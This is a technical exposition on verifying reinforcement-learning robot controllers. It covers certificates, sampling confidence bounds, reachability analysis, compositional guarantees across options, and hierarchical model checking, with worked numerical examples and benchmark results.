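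In the 2022 experiments, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles. The policies in those tests could change during training. When Žikelić and colleagues fixed a briefly trained policy and learned only V, they could not certify it on any of the three tasks. When they let the policy change as well, they obtained guarantees of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still could not certify the pendulum policy. Someone verifying an existing option may therefore get no guarantee, and any guarantee obtained by retraining applies to the retrained option.

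*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also notes that existing deep policies often fail certification, which leads to repeated retraining with no clear indication of what to improve. It too trains the controller and certificate together, in this case for continuous-time systems, so that the certificate's conditions guide the controller. When the dynamics change after certification, *VeRecycle* (2025) reclaims guarantees from the old certificate, which could help if, say, the floor in one room becomes more slippery.

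### Joining certificates along a task graph

The 2023 paper applies certificates to a task much like the robot's. An agent has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms, from one corner to the opposite one, without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. The method produced no guarantee when applied to the whole trip at once. The policy, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, occasionally hit a wall.

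They then drew a graph whose nodes are small squares at the centres of the rooms and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks, such as "get from this square to that one without touching a wall". The algorithm, CLAPS, goes through the nodes in an order that never requires going back. For each edge it searches for the highest probability that it can certify, with a time limit of four hours per task. It gives the starting square the value 1, and gives every other node the best value of

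(value of the previous node) × (certified probability of the edge).

Multiplying the edges' guarantees is valid because each one holds from every state in its starting square, wherever in that square the previous option ended. CLAPS skips edges from nodes whose value is already below the required total, since no later option can raise that value.

The certified edges have guarantees between 57.7% and 75.1%. The only three-edge chain to the goal has guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the paper reports a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole task. The route through the bottom right room looked simplest, but it could not be used because certification failed there, which is a good argument for letting an algorithm choose among several routes.

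A 33% guarantee is weak evidence of safety. To guarantee 99% over three crossings, each would need about 99.7%. The figure is probably low more because of the certificates than because of the agent, since none of the plotted trajectories for the three policies touched a wall. But a verifier can't rely on that better performance without proving it. Žikelić and colleagues did, however, certify short options in a setting where their method failed on the full task.

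### Sampling

If neither calculation nor a certificate is practical, the verifier can run the option many times in a simulator and count the failures. This works with any policy and any number of dimensions, provided that each run gives a clear result. The time limit ensures that it does, because after 80 steps the robot either has or hasn't reached the doorway safely. Without a limit, a robot that is still wandering might yet arrive.

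Suppose all runs start from the same entry state and are independent. Hoeffding's inequality says that after n runs, the observed success rate exceeds the true one by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives a margin of

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 300 runs, the margin is √(2.996/600), or about 0.071. An observed success rate of 0.99 therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least about 0.92. A two-sided interval, which also bounds the true rate from above, has a margin of 0.078.

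The inequality uses the same margin whatever the success rate, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. When no failures are observed, the bound follows from the probability that an option with failure rate q completes n runs without a failure, which is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001, this drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001.

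| Runs | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate, Hoeffding | Upper limit on failure rate, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.0010 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.0026 |

(All limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence.) To reach a margin of 0.001 with Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier would need about 1.5 million runs.

A good option can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.0005, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. The verifier should fix the number of runs in advance, because Budde and colleagues show that adding runs until the interval looks good enough makes even the exact interval unsound. They also found that many tools use intervals based on the normal distribution, which miss the true rate more often than their stated confidence level allows.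 The textbook version is at its worst when no run fails. After 300 successes in 300 runs, its width is zero, which would mean that failure is impossible.

The choice of starting states matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the robot never fails from the right side of the doorway but fails one time in ten from the left, and only one run in 200 starts on the left. Its average failure rate is 0.0005, so it has the same 22% chance of passing. The result would be correct for that mixture of entries but would badly understate the failure rate from the left.

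To get a guarantee that covers every entry state, the verifier has to test each one separately. With three entry cells, that takes about 9,000 runs. The confidence stays at 95%, because the guarantee is false only if an unsafe cell passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the entry states form a continuous range, the verifier can't test them one by one and needs an argument that nearby states behave alike.

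### Reachability analysis of neural controllers

Reachability analysis can handle a continuous range of entry states. It starts with the whole range and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could occupy one step later, then two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets touches the stairwell and the last one lies inside the exit region, the option succeeds from every entry state.

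The exact sets are usually too hard to compute for a neural controller, so tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the simplest version. A program treats the controller and the dynamics as one function, computes upper and lower bounds for each coordinate of the next state, and uses the resulting box as the input for the next step.

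The method ignores how likely disturbances are, so it would report failure in the grid example because the robot could slip towards the stairs at every step. The verifier can instead choose a range that contains each step's disturbance with high probability, for example 0.99999, and prove safety for that range. Over 50 steps, the chance of leaving the range at least once is at most 0.0005, so the option is safe with probability at least 0.9995.

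A box always includes some states that the robot can't reach. If the robot is fast only when it is far from the wall, a box with limits on speed and distance also contains the combination "fast and close to the wall". The calculation for the next step has to include that combination, so the error grows. For example, if a system rotates a square of states by 3 degrees per step, the true set never changes size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 5% wider each time. The box is 12 times too wide after 50 steps and more than 10²¹ times too wide after 1,000.

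Short options help because the over-approximation in such analyses grows with the horizon, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) confirm in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the over-approximation, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Another remedy is to analyse several steps together and draw a box only at the end. In the rotation example, drawing a box every 10 steps reduces the excess width after 50 steps from a factor of 12 to 4.8, and drawing a single box at the end reduces it to 1.4. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that this gives tighter sets but takes more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses more flexible shapes than boxes. An exact description in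 these shapes becomes more complex with network size and the number of steps, so the method caps the complexity, which makes the set looser. For systems that keep moving between control decisions, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's output at each decision, then encloses all motion until the next one.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shorten the forward analysis by also working backwards from the end. To show the system reaches its goal, they calculate a set of states from which it certainly gets there, and check that the forward set lies inside it. To show it avoids danger, they calculate a set containing every state from which it might reach a bad state, and check that the forward set doesn't overlap it. If these backward sets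 are inexact, the first must be too small and the second too large.

The simplified car task, with four state variables and 50 steps, is about as long as crossing one room. For the largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while the combined method took 385 seconds for reaching the goal and 409 for avoiding danger. For a simplified aircraft with six state variables, forward analysis of just 10 steps took between 1.6 and 2 hours, and the combined method was slower overall. These systems are small for robotics, so even a single option can be too long or have too many dimensions for these methods.

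Dividing a long task into options also stops the error from accumulating, provided that the computed set of possible end states for each option fits inside the entry set of the next. The next analysis then starts from that entry set, so the excess width from the previous option no longer matters. If the end box is 3.5 cells wide and the doorway is only 3, the verifier cannot give a guarantee, even if the robot's true end states would fit easily.

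The handover loses information even when the box fits. If the next entry set is a plain box, it bounds each coordinate separately and drops any connection between them. A robot may always arrive either slow or well centred, but the next analysis must allow for it arriving both fast and off-centre. The next option must be safe from those states too, which may mean training it for arrivals that never happen or describing the entry set with a more complex shape.

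## Combining option guarantees into a guarantee for the whole task

Once every option has a guarantee, the verifier can multiply the guarantees along a route, as CLAPS does, if the options can be run in sequence. Neary and colleagues give the exact conditions for this and build a small, coarse MDP from the options. The MDP also covers plans with a choice of routes.

### Fitting the options together

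Neary and colleagues call a collection of options composable if each option's exit set lies entirely inside or entirely outside every other option's entry set. Suppose "cross room 6" can end in any of the doorway's three cells, but engineers tested "cross room 7" only from the middle and right-hand cells. These options are not composable, because no guarantee covers a robot that arrives in the left-hand cell. The verifier can extend the room 7 guarantee to that cell, probably with a lower p, or count an arrival there as a failure of the room 6 option.

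A safety margin makes the condition easier to meet. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to a wheeled robot outdoors. An option may start anywhere within 3 metres of its intended starting point and 0.5 radians of the intended heading, but it ends only when the robot is within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of its goal. That goal is the next option's intended starting point, so the next option can start wherever the previous one ends.

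The entry sets also determine the coarse states. Two fine states belong to the same coarse state if exactly the same options can start in them, and the target states form a separate goal state. For the robot, the coarse states are therefore doorways instead of rooms. An option leads to the next doorway with its guaranteed probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. The failure state is absorbing, meaning the model never leaves it. Falling down the stairs and running out of time both lead there.

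A plan assigns an option to each coarse state, and solving the reach-avoid equation then gives the plan's probability of reaching the goal. With 20 doorways, a computer can solve the equation almost instantly.

### Why the coarse answer is a lower bound

Neary and colleagues' Theorem 1 links this number to the real task. If the options are composable, and each one succeeds with probability at least p from every state in its entry set, then

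P(the fine model reaches the target) ≥ P(the coarse model reaches the goal)

for every plan.

The proof splits the coarse probability into a sum over all sequences of options that lead to the goal. Crossing 20 rooms in a row has only one such sequence, with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀. For each sequence, the proof shows, one option at a time, that the total probability of all the fine runs that carry it out is at least the probability of the sequence.

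The runs that have just completed room 6 are spread over the doorway cells in unknown proportions, but composability ensures that "cross room 7" can start from all of these cells. Its probability of success is at least p₇ from each cell, so the average is at least p₇ whatever the proportions are. Adding room 7 to the sequence therefore multiplies the fine probability by at least p₇ and the coarse probability by exactly p₇. No fine run belongs to two sequences, so adding up the probabilities of the sequences doesn't count any run twice.

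This argument doesn't assume that failures in different rooms are independent. In the earlier example of rooms 7 and 8, multiplying the average success rates slightly overstated the true value of 0.891. Multiplying the worst-entry values gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, a pessimistic but valid lower bound.

However, the fine state must include everything that carries over from one option to the next. If a wheel wears down during the trip and the model omits the wear, the robot may cross room 20 less reliably than it did in any test with a fresh wheel. Memory can cause the same problem. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act on a history of observations. The proof uses only the history since the current option began. A policy that remembered earlier rooms could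 behave differently from the same entry state, and the option guarantee would not cover that behavior.

### Dividing a required probability among the options

Engineers can also use the theorem in reverse, to work out how reliable each option must be when a customer requires 0.95 for the whole task before anyone has trained the options. Neary and colleagues use an optimiser to choose the plan and the option requirements together. It minimises the sum of all the p values, subject to the plan reaching the goal in the coarse model with probability at least 0.95.

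The optimiser expresses this condition with a variable x(s, c), the expected number of times the plan runs option c in coarse state s. The expected number of options started in a state must equal the expected number of arrivals there, plus one if it is the initial state. Because the equations multiply x by p, the problem is harder than linear programming, but an off-the-shelf solver can find the best solution for a model of this size.

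The same variables show how the options share a failure budget. If the plan always ends in the goal or the failure state, its total failure probability is

Σ x(s, c) · (1 − p(c)), summed over all coarse states and options.

An option that runs ten times on average uses ten times as much of the failure budget as an equally reliable option that runs once. On a single trip through 20 rooms, each room's option runs at most once, so the total failure probability is at most the sum of the rooms' failure rates. The rooms don't need equal shares of the budget. If the total budget is 0.001 and room 7's failure rate can't be reduced below 0.0005, the other 19 rooms have to share the remaining 0.0005, or about 0.000026 each.

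An option outside the plan can have a requirement of 0, while each option in a plan with a 0.95 target needs at least 0.95. Minimising the sum of the requirements therefore favours the route with the fewest options, even if it is the most dangerous one. The method corrects this during training by estimating the success rate of the option it has just trained after each round, then running the optimiser again. Once an option has used up its training budget, the method caps its requirement at its estimated success rate. The process ends with a plan that meets the target or a finding that no such plan exists.

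### The labyrinth experiment

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with 1,600 states, each a combination of position and orientation. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different one. The agent has to reach the goal without touching lava with probability at least 0.95, using some of 12 available options.

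The optimiser first chose the shortest route, which uses four options and passes through rooms with lava. It required the option for the upper lava room to succeed with probability 0.97, but that option reached only 0.88 after using its full budget of 500,000 training steps. This ruled out any plan relying on it, so the optimiser switched to a longer route that avoids the lava. The new route uses five options, each required to succeed with probability 0.99, which gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 for the whole route. After further training, the predicted success probability of the whole task rose above 0.95. All ten repetitions, run with different random seeds, gave the same result.

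Neary and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the lava room to the slips. But in the 2023 version of the experiment, an agent that saw only images of its immediate surroundings reached an estimated 0.94 in the same room, so the figure of 0.88 was probably a limit of that training run, and a better policy existed. The image-based agent also had to take the longer route, because its predicted probability for the whole task was 0.91. An automatic detour shows that the available option is inadequate, but the room may still be passable.

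The method needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single policy for the whole task needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues say this is "not a fair comparison", because their method receives the entry and exit sets in advance. In a version where the agent rolls a ball through the labyrinth, the options met the target after 450,000 steps, but the single policy still failed after 13 million.

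### From estimates to guarantees

The coarse model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates for the full labyrinth, which suggests that they are good enough for planning. But they provide weaker assurance than the theorem, which requires each p to be a lower bound that holds for every entry state. Neary and colleagues estimated each p from 300 runs that started at random entry states, so it is only an average over those states.

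The number of runs is also small. Suppose each of the five options on the longer route failed in 3 of its 300 runs, just meeting the 0.99 requirement. To have 95% confidence in all five lower bounds at once, the verifier needs 99% confidence in each. The exact binomial bound is then about 0.967 per option, and the product is about 0.845. The method also tests an option after every training round and stops training it when the estimate is high enough, so a mediocre option has several chances to pass by luck. A final test with fresh runs would solve that problem. Proving a bound for the whole entry set would solve the others, but Marzari and colleagues note that verifying common types of neural network is NP-hard, so the worst cases can take exponentially long.

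The outdoor robot example shows how to check such a result by hand. Its task also had a target of 0.95, and the first route used six options. Their listed requirements are 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.90. The robot seems to have met the target only because further training raised the fifth option's estimated success probability from 0.90 to 1.00, which brought the product of the estimates to 0.951. Each estimate came from 100 simulated runs, and even 100 successes in 100 runs support only a lower bound of 0.97 on an option's success probability at 95% confidence.

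When Neary and colleagues put a barricade in this robot's path, one option's success rate dropped to zero, and the optimiser found a route around the other side of a building. The new route reused two options and needed four new ones. It worked in all five runs of a detailed simulation but failed on the real robot, which could not turn sharply enough in one place, probably because of loose gravel. The engineers relaxed the heading required there and retrained that option and its two neighbours, whose entry or exit sets had also changed. Dividing the task into options limited the retraining to these three, but it did not reveal the problem in advance, because the simulator did not model the gravel accurately.

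### Risk over 20 rooms

Safety targets are usually much stricter than 0.95. If each of the 20 rooms has a failure rate of 0.001, the robot fails on about 2% of trips, since 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 0.0198. For the whole trip to have a failure rate of 0.001, each room needs a failure rate of about 0.00005.

Showing this by sampling takes many runs. For one room, 95% confidence requires about 60,000 runs without a failure, the point at which (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ drops below 0.05. This is enough if all 20 rooms are identical. If they are all different, the verifier has 20 claims that could each be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, it needs 99.75% confidence in each, which takes about 120,000 runs per room without a failure.

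| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free runs per room tested | Total crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 identical rooms, each below 0.00005 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 20 different rooms, each below 0.00005 | 120,000 | 2.4 million |
| 20 different rooms, whole trip below 0.001 | 3,000 | 60,000 |

(These figures are for one entry state per room.)

The last row of the table requires far fewer crossings because it pools the evidence from all the rooms. If the whole trip fails with probability 0.001 or more, 3,000 runs in every room will produce at least one failure with a probability of about 95%. Seeing no failures is therefore good evidence about the trip as a whole, although it does not show that any particular room's failure probability is below 0.00005. Testing 3,000 complete trips would take the same number of crossings, so dividing the task into options doesn't reduce the amount of testing for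 a single fixed route. Requiring a separate strict guarantee for each room takes 40 times as many crossings.

Separate guarantees are useful when people reuse or replace options. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. Every option needed in the fourth already had an estimated success rate from the earlier labyrinths, so the coarse model could predict, before the agent took a step there, that the task would meet its 0.95 target. Tests of complete trips through the first three labyrinths would not have supported this prediction.

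Even very good options would often fail the strictest test in the table. To have a 90% chance of completing 2.4 million crossings without a failure, they would need a true failure rate of about 4 in 100 million, more than a thousand times lower than the permitted rate. A realistic test would have to allow some failures and use even more runs. At this level, exact calculation is far more practical if the model is small enough.

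Letting the robot retry could reduce the risk, at least after harmless failures such as running out of time. The verifier would have to add a coarse state for "stuck but safe", with its own option and guarantee. However, the second attempt may not be independent of the first. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) considers a robot that has to choose the right strategy for each of N subtasks. Before its first attempt at each subtask, it can identify the right strategy with probability at most ρ. If a failed attempt changes nothing in the policy's input, a deterministic policy makes the same choice again, so its probability of completing all the subtasks is at most ρᴺ however often it retries. With ρ = 0.9 and 20 subtasks, this bound is about 0.12.

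### Lower and upper bounds for every exit

Neary and colleagues' coarse model counts any exit except the intended one as a failure. If the robot leaves room 7 by a side door, the trip counts as failed even if there is a safe route from that door. In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2020) allow an option to end in any of several regions and store a lower and an upper bound on the probability of ending in each. These bounds are the smallest and largest probabilities across all entry states.

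Their model includes rewards and discounting, which a plain reach-avoid property doesn't need. Without them, the lower value of a region r is 1 at the goal and elsewhere

V_low(r) = max over options o of Σ P_low(r, o, r′) · V_low(r′), summed over the possible next regions r′.

Suppose the robot reaches the far door of room 7 with probability at least 0.95 from every entry, and a side door with probability at least 0.03. If the rest of the trip is certain to succeed from the far door and succeeds with probability 0.9 from the side door, the lower value is 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.977. Neary and colleagues' model would give 0.95. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 applies here too, so 0.977 is a valid guarantee.

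Replacing "low" with "high" throughout gives an upper value, capped at 1. For rooms 7 and 8, where the crossing probabilities are 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the entry, the overall probability lies between 0.81 and 0.98. The plan therefore meets a requirement of 0.80 and fails one of 0.99. A requirement of 0.85 falls inside the interval, so the verifier must refine the model to settle whether the plan meets it.

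Jothimurugan and colleagues also limit how much worse the plan with the best lower value can be than the best plan using the same options. This theorem requires

(number of regions) × ε < 1 − γ,

where ε is the largest gap between an upper and a lower transition bound, and γ is the discount factor. With 20 regions and γ = 0.95, ε has to be below 0.0025. An undiscounted safety probability has γ = 1, so the condition can never hold and the theorem does not apply. The lower value is still a valid guarantee, but the plan chosen by maximising it may be much more cautious than necessary.

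Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that computing the bounds is intractable for continuous states in general, so in most of their experiments they used averages over the entry states, which come with no guarantee. Their algorithm alternates between planning and updating its record of where the robot actually enters each region. Without the updates, the robot performed poorly and often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, in states that the original averages had hardly covered. Small regions at the doorways worked best, and regions covering whole rooms worked badly, presumably because entry states in a large region differ more.

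### Repairing a task that the options cannot meet

When no plan meets the target, Neary and colleagues advise the designer to accept a lower probability, train for longer or break the task into smaller pieces. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents a program called AutoSpec that automates part of this work. AutoSpec starts from a task graph like the one CLAPS uses. When a trained option falls short of the required probability, it examines sample runs and tries several changes to the task.

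| Change to the task | How AutoSpec makes it | Success rate in a targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Keep the part around states that successful runs reached | 15% to 85% |
| Enlarge the area to avoid | Add the region around the last few states of unsafe runs | 30% to 75% |
| Add a waypoint | Place it around the midpoints of successful runs | 20% to 90% |
| Restrict the starting region | Separate good starting states from bad ones | 40% to 80% |
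| Take another route | Link to the target through another region in the graph | From 0% on the direct route |

All of these changes are sound, meaning that any run that satisfies the new task also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore can't improve its results by dropping a safety requirement. It may fail to find a repair even if one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that no method can be both sound and complete, because the general problem is undecidable for continuous systems.

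In a maze of 100 rooms, the repairs raised the success rate of the whole task from nearly zero to about 60%. In a version with randomly generated walls and regions, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and the average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. A 60% success rate is far too low for a safety case, and it is a product of sampled estimates, as in Neary and colleagues' experiments. The repairs make a task easier to learn, but a verifier still has to bound each new option afterwards.

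Restricting an option's starting region needs particular care because it can make the preceding option fail more often. Suppose "cross room 7" fails too often from the left-hand cell, so engineers remove that cell from its starting region. This improves the option's guarantee. But if the room 6 option leaves the robot in that cell in one run out of 20, those runs now count as failures, and the room 6 option's success probability falls by 0.05 unless the engineers retrain it to end elsewhere.

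AutoSpec also needs successful runs to learn from. One training algorithm spread its training thinly over all the edges of the 100-room task and had no successes on three of them. AutoSpec could only report that it was unable to repair those three edges.

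## Checking large hierarchies without analysing every part in full

A verifier who combines option guarantees needs a figure for every option. That is manageable for 20 rooms, but a model of a mail system or a computer network can have 200,000 parts. At that size, the verifier can save work by analysing identical parts once and computing only rough bounds for parts that barely affect the answer.

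### Reusing identical parts

In a hierarchical state machine, a state can stand for another machine, much as a line of a program can call a subroutine. Several states can refer to the same submachine, which is then described only once. Alur (2003), in *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines*, attributes the compactness of these machines to this sharing and points out that about log n levels of nesting are enough to count to n.

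Suppose machine M₀ crosses one room, M₁ runs M₀ twice, M₂ runs M₁ twice, and so on. M₂₀ crosses 2²⁰ rooms, or about a million, although its description contains only one room and 40 references. If each room has 1,000 cells, the flattened machine has about a billion states, and each further level doubles that number.

Rajeev Alur and Mihalis Yannakakis show in *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* (2001) that a verifier can check a hierarchical machine without expanding its hierarchy into a flat machine. Their algorithms check linear-time requirements, which are statements about individual runs, in time polynomial in the size of the hierarchical description.

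The reason is easiest to see with probabilities. If M₀ has one entry and one exit and succeeds with probability p, then M₁ succeeds with probability p², M₂ with p⁴, and M₂₀ with p raised to the power 2²⁰. One analysis of a room and 20 squarings therefore replace a calculation on a billion states. (With p = 0.999999, the answer is only about 0.35.)

For a rule such as "recharge before entering room 12", the outcome also depends on whether the robot has already recharged when it enters a submachine. The verifier analyses each submachine once for each of these two cases, however many copies of it the hierarchy contains. A more complicated rule requires more cases, and a submachine with several entries and exits needs a result for each entry-exit pair.

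The saving disappears when parts differ even slightly, as with the slippery floor earlier. A single room also needs several analyses if the robot moves differently at different battery levels.

### The macro-MDP

Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, handle parts that are similar but not identical. They divide the states of an ordinary MDP into parts, each with exactly one entry state and possibly several exits. A room with a three-cell doorway must therefore appear three times, once for each entry cell.

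The macro-MDP keeps only the entry state of each part and any states that belong to no larger part. It replaces the rest of each part with its exit probabilities and the expected reward collected inside, both calculated for the policy that is best for that part on its own. The reward can be time, energy or any other quantity that adds up along a run. It can also express the probability of reaching a target, because a single reward of 1 on arrival has an expected value equal to that probability.

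Junges and Spaan's Theorem 1 states that the macro-MDP and the fine model have exactly the same maximum expected reward, whereas Neary and colleagues' theorem gives only a lower bound. The proof compares the equations that the two models satisfy. In both, the value of an entry state e is

V(e) = R(e) + Σ P(e, x) · V(x), summed over the exits x,

where R(e) is the expected reward inside the part and P(e, x) is the probability of leaving through x. Runs that leave through one exit may collect more reward than runs that leave through another, but expected rewards simply add up, so one average per part is enough.

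The theorem requires what Junges and Spaan call optimal local subpolicies. This means that someone who chooses the best policy for each part separately can still complete these choices to a policy that is best overall. They give two conditions, either of which is sufficient for a part:

- The part has only one exit, so every policy leads to the same place.
- The part contains no choices, so there is only one policy.

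The second condition always holds when engineers have fixed the robot's options and nothing else in the model makes choices, so the assumption is harmless when checking a finished controller in a purely random environment. It matters when the verifier also wants to find the best controller, or when someone else can act, such as a person who may shut doors. For example, the worst moment to shut a door in room 7 can depend on what lies behind the other door.

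Tasks that can fail are an important intermediate case, in which a room has two exits, "crossed" and "failed". The best policy for the room is usually the one most likely to end in "crossed". Junges and Spaan let the verifier name the preferred exit for each part. But the verifier has to be sure that this exit is always the better one and that nothing else about the crossing, such as the remaining battery charge, matters later.

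### Intervals and templates

The computer still has to analyse every different part to build the macro-MDP. Junges and Spaan avoid most of this work by starting with an interval for each part's expected reward instead of an exact figure. Before any analysis, that reward could be anything from 0 upwards. The program finds the smallest and largest total rewards that the intervals allow, and the true total must lie between them.

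To narrow many intervals at once, the method describes similar parts with a template, an MDP in which some probabilities are parameters. For instance, all rooms with the same floor plan could share one template whose parameter is the chance of slipping. The program then bounds the template's results over a range of slip probabilities, and these bounds apply to every room whose slip probability falls in that range.

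Junges and Spaan illustrate this with a protocol that sends a token over an unreliable channel. In each call, the sender repeats a message until it gets through, and the receiver then repeats an acknowledgement until that gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each stage takes 1/p attempts on average, and the call takes 2/p. The channel's quality changes between calls, and p ranges from 0.32 to about 0.78. A full analysis gives an expected total time of about 12.3.

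With a single interval for all channel settings, a call takes between 2.56 and 6.25 attempts on average. Three calls therefore take between 7.68 and 18.75. The method then splits the settings into two groups:

| Channel | Range of p | Expected time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.32 to 0.40 | 5.00 to 6.25 |
| Good | 0.50 to 0.78 | 2.56 to 4.00 |

With an average of one call on a poor channel and two on a good one, the bounds on the total narrow to 5 + 2 × 2.56 = 10.12 and 6.25 + 2 × 4 = 14.25. If the requirement is an expected time below 15, these bounds show that the protocol meets it, which the first pair could not, and no channel setting needs an exact analysis. A limit of 12 would need further refinement, which would eventually show that the protocol does not meet it.

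### The refinement loop

The full algorithm repeats this process automatically:

1. It takes the group of parts with the highest priority.
2. If the group contains one part, it analyses that part exactly. Otherwise, it bounds the template over the group's range of parameters and splits the group in two.
3. Every eight rounds, it recalculates the lower and upper bounds for the whole system.
4. It stops when the lower bound is at least a chosen fraction of the upper bound, such as 90%.

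A group's priority depends on how wide its interval is and how often the system is expected to visit its parts. A wide interval doesn't matter if the best plan never visits those parts. The algorithm estimates the number of visits from its current best plan, using the midpoints of the intervals, and analyses the most frequently visited parts individually.

Suppose the robot's failure rate on a trip through 20 rooms must be below 0.01. A template bound over all the floors gives each room a failure rate between 0.0001 and 0.002, so the trip's failure rate is between about 0.002 and 0.04. Splitting the rooms gives 15 dry ones, with rates of at most 0.0003, and five wet ones, with rates of at most 0.002. The upper bound falls to 15 × 0.0003 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.0145, which is still too high. If exact analysis then gives each wet room a rate of 0.001, the upper bound is 0.0095 and the trip meets its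 requirement. The verifier has done three template analyses and five exact ones, without analysing any dry room individually.

The bounds are valid at every stage, so the user can stop the algorithm at any time. The algorithm always finishes, because there are only finitely many parts and it can analyse all of them exactly if necessary. In that worst case, it does more work than analysing every part exactly from the start.

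The method is less effective when the parts contain choices and have several exits. A group of such parts has no single best policy, so the bounds on its exit probabilities must cover every policy and may be very loose. A robot with fixed options does not have this problem.

### Benchmark results

Junges and Spaan tested a prototype on models of networks, job schedulers and robots, with about 10 million to a billion fine-grained states, on a laptop with an 8 GB memory limit. They estimate that each state takes about 128 bytes, so storing a billion states without the hierarchy would take 128 GB. Compressed representations would not help much, because the parts all differ slightly.

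The table below compares the refinement loop with an exact analysis of every part, which already uses the hierarchy. The last three columns give the time the loop took until the lower bound reached 50%, 90% and 95% of the upper bound.

| Instance | Fine states, roughly | Parts | Every part | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail, 12 | 1 billion | 236,802 | 738 s | 16 s | 43 s | 130 s |
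| mail, 10 | 1 billion | 173,857 | 552 s | 8 s | 21 s | 48 s |
| corr, 11,8,200 | 100 million | 624 | 689 s | 51 s | 313 s | 568 s |
| netw, 30,80 | 100 million | 9,801 | 62 s | 8 s | 34 s | 48 s |
| netw, 50,80 | 100 million | 9,801 | 62 s | 16 s | 94 s | 112 s |

On the larger mail instance, refinement was 17 times faster than analysing every part at 90% precision. Even at 95%, it analysed only 703 of the 236,802 parts individually. On the larger network instance, it was slower than analysing every part. The macro-MDP there has about a million states, and the algorithm spent 62% of its time (at 95% precision) analysing it repeatedly. Refinement saves time when most of the work lies inside the parts, but saves little when the top level is itself very large.

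The precision is relative, so it matters which probability the verifier bounds. For a system with a failure rate of about 0.001, bounds of 0.00095 and 0.00105 on that rate meet the 90% standard and are tight enough for most purposes. Bounds of 0.9 and 1 on the success rate also meet the standard, but they allow a failure rate of up to 10%. For a safety claim, the verifier should therefore run the algorithm on the probability of failure.

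### Trade-offs between exits

When a part has choices and several useful exits, its best policy can depend on what comes after the part. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two exits. One policy reaches exit 1 with probability 0.2 and exit 2 with probability 0.7, while another reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2.

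If the rest of the task succeeds with probability 0.8 from exit 1 and 0.3 from exit 2, the second policy is better:

- First policy: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37
- Second policy: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

If the success probabilities after the exits are 0.2 and 0.7, the order reverses, and the policies score 0.53 and 0.26. A macro-MDP that kept only one of the policies would give the wrong optimum in one of these cases.

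The remedy is to keep every policy that could be best for some continuation. These policies form a Pareto curve, on which the robot can improve its chance of reaching one exit only by reducing its chance of reaching another. Tossing a coin to choose between the two policies gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.45, so points on the line between the two policies' points are achievable too.

Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, compute such curves approximately, since an exact curve may involve far too many policies. The algorithm picks a weight for each exit and runs an ordinary check for the policy with the highest weighted total. That policy gives a point that the robot can certainly achieve. Its total also gives a limit that no policy can exceed. In the example, if 0.54 is the highest possible total for the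 weights 0.8 and 0.3, every policy must satisfy

0.8 × (probability of exit 1) + 0.3 × (probability of exit 2) ≤ 0.54.

Repeating this with other weights produces an inner and an outer curve, and the true curve lies between them. The algorithm then replaces each part with a small MDP that has one action for each corner of the curve, and joins these small models. The inner curves give a sound lower bound for the whole system, and the outer curves give a sound upper bound.

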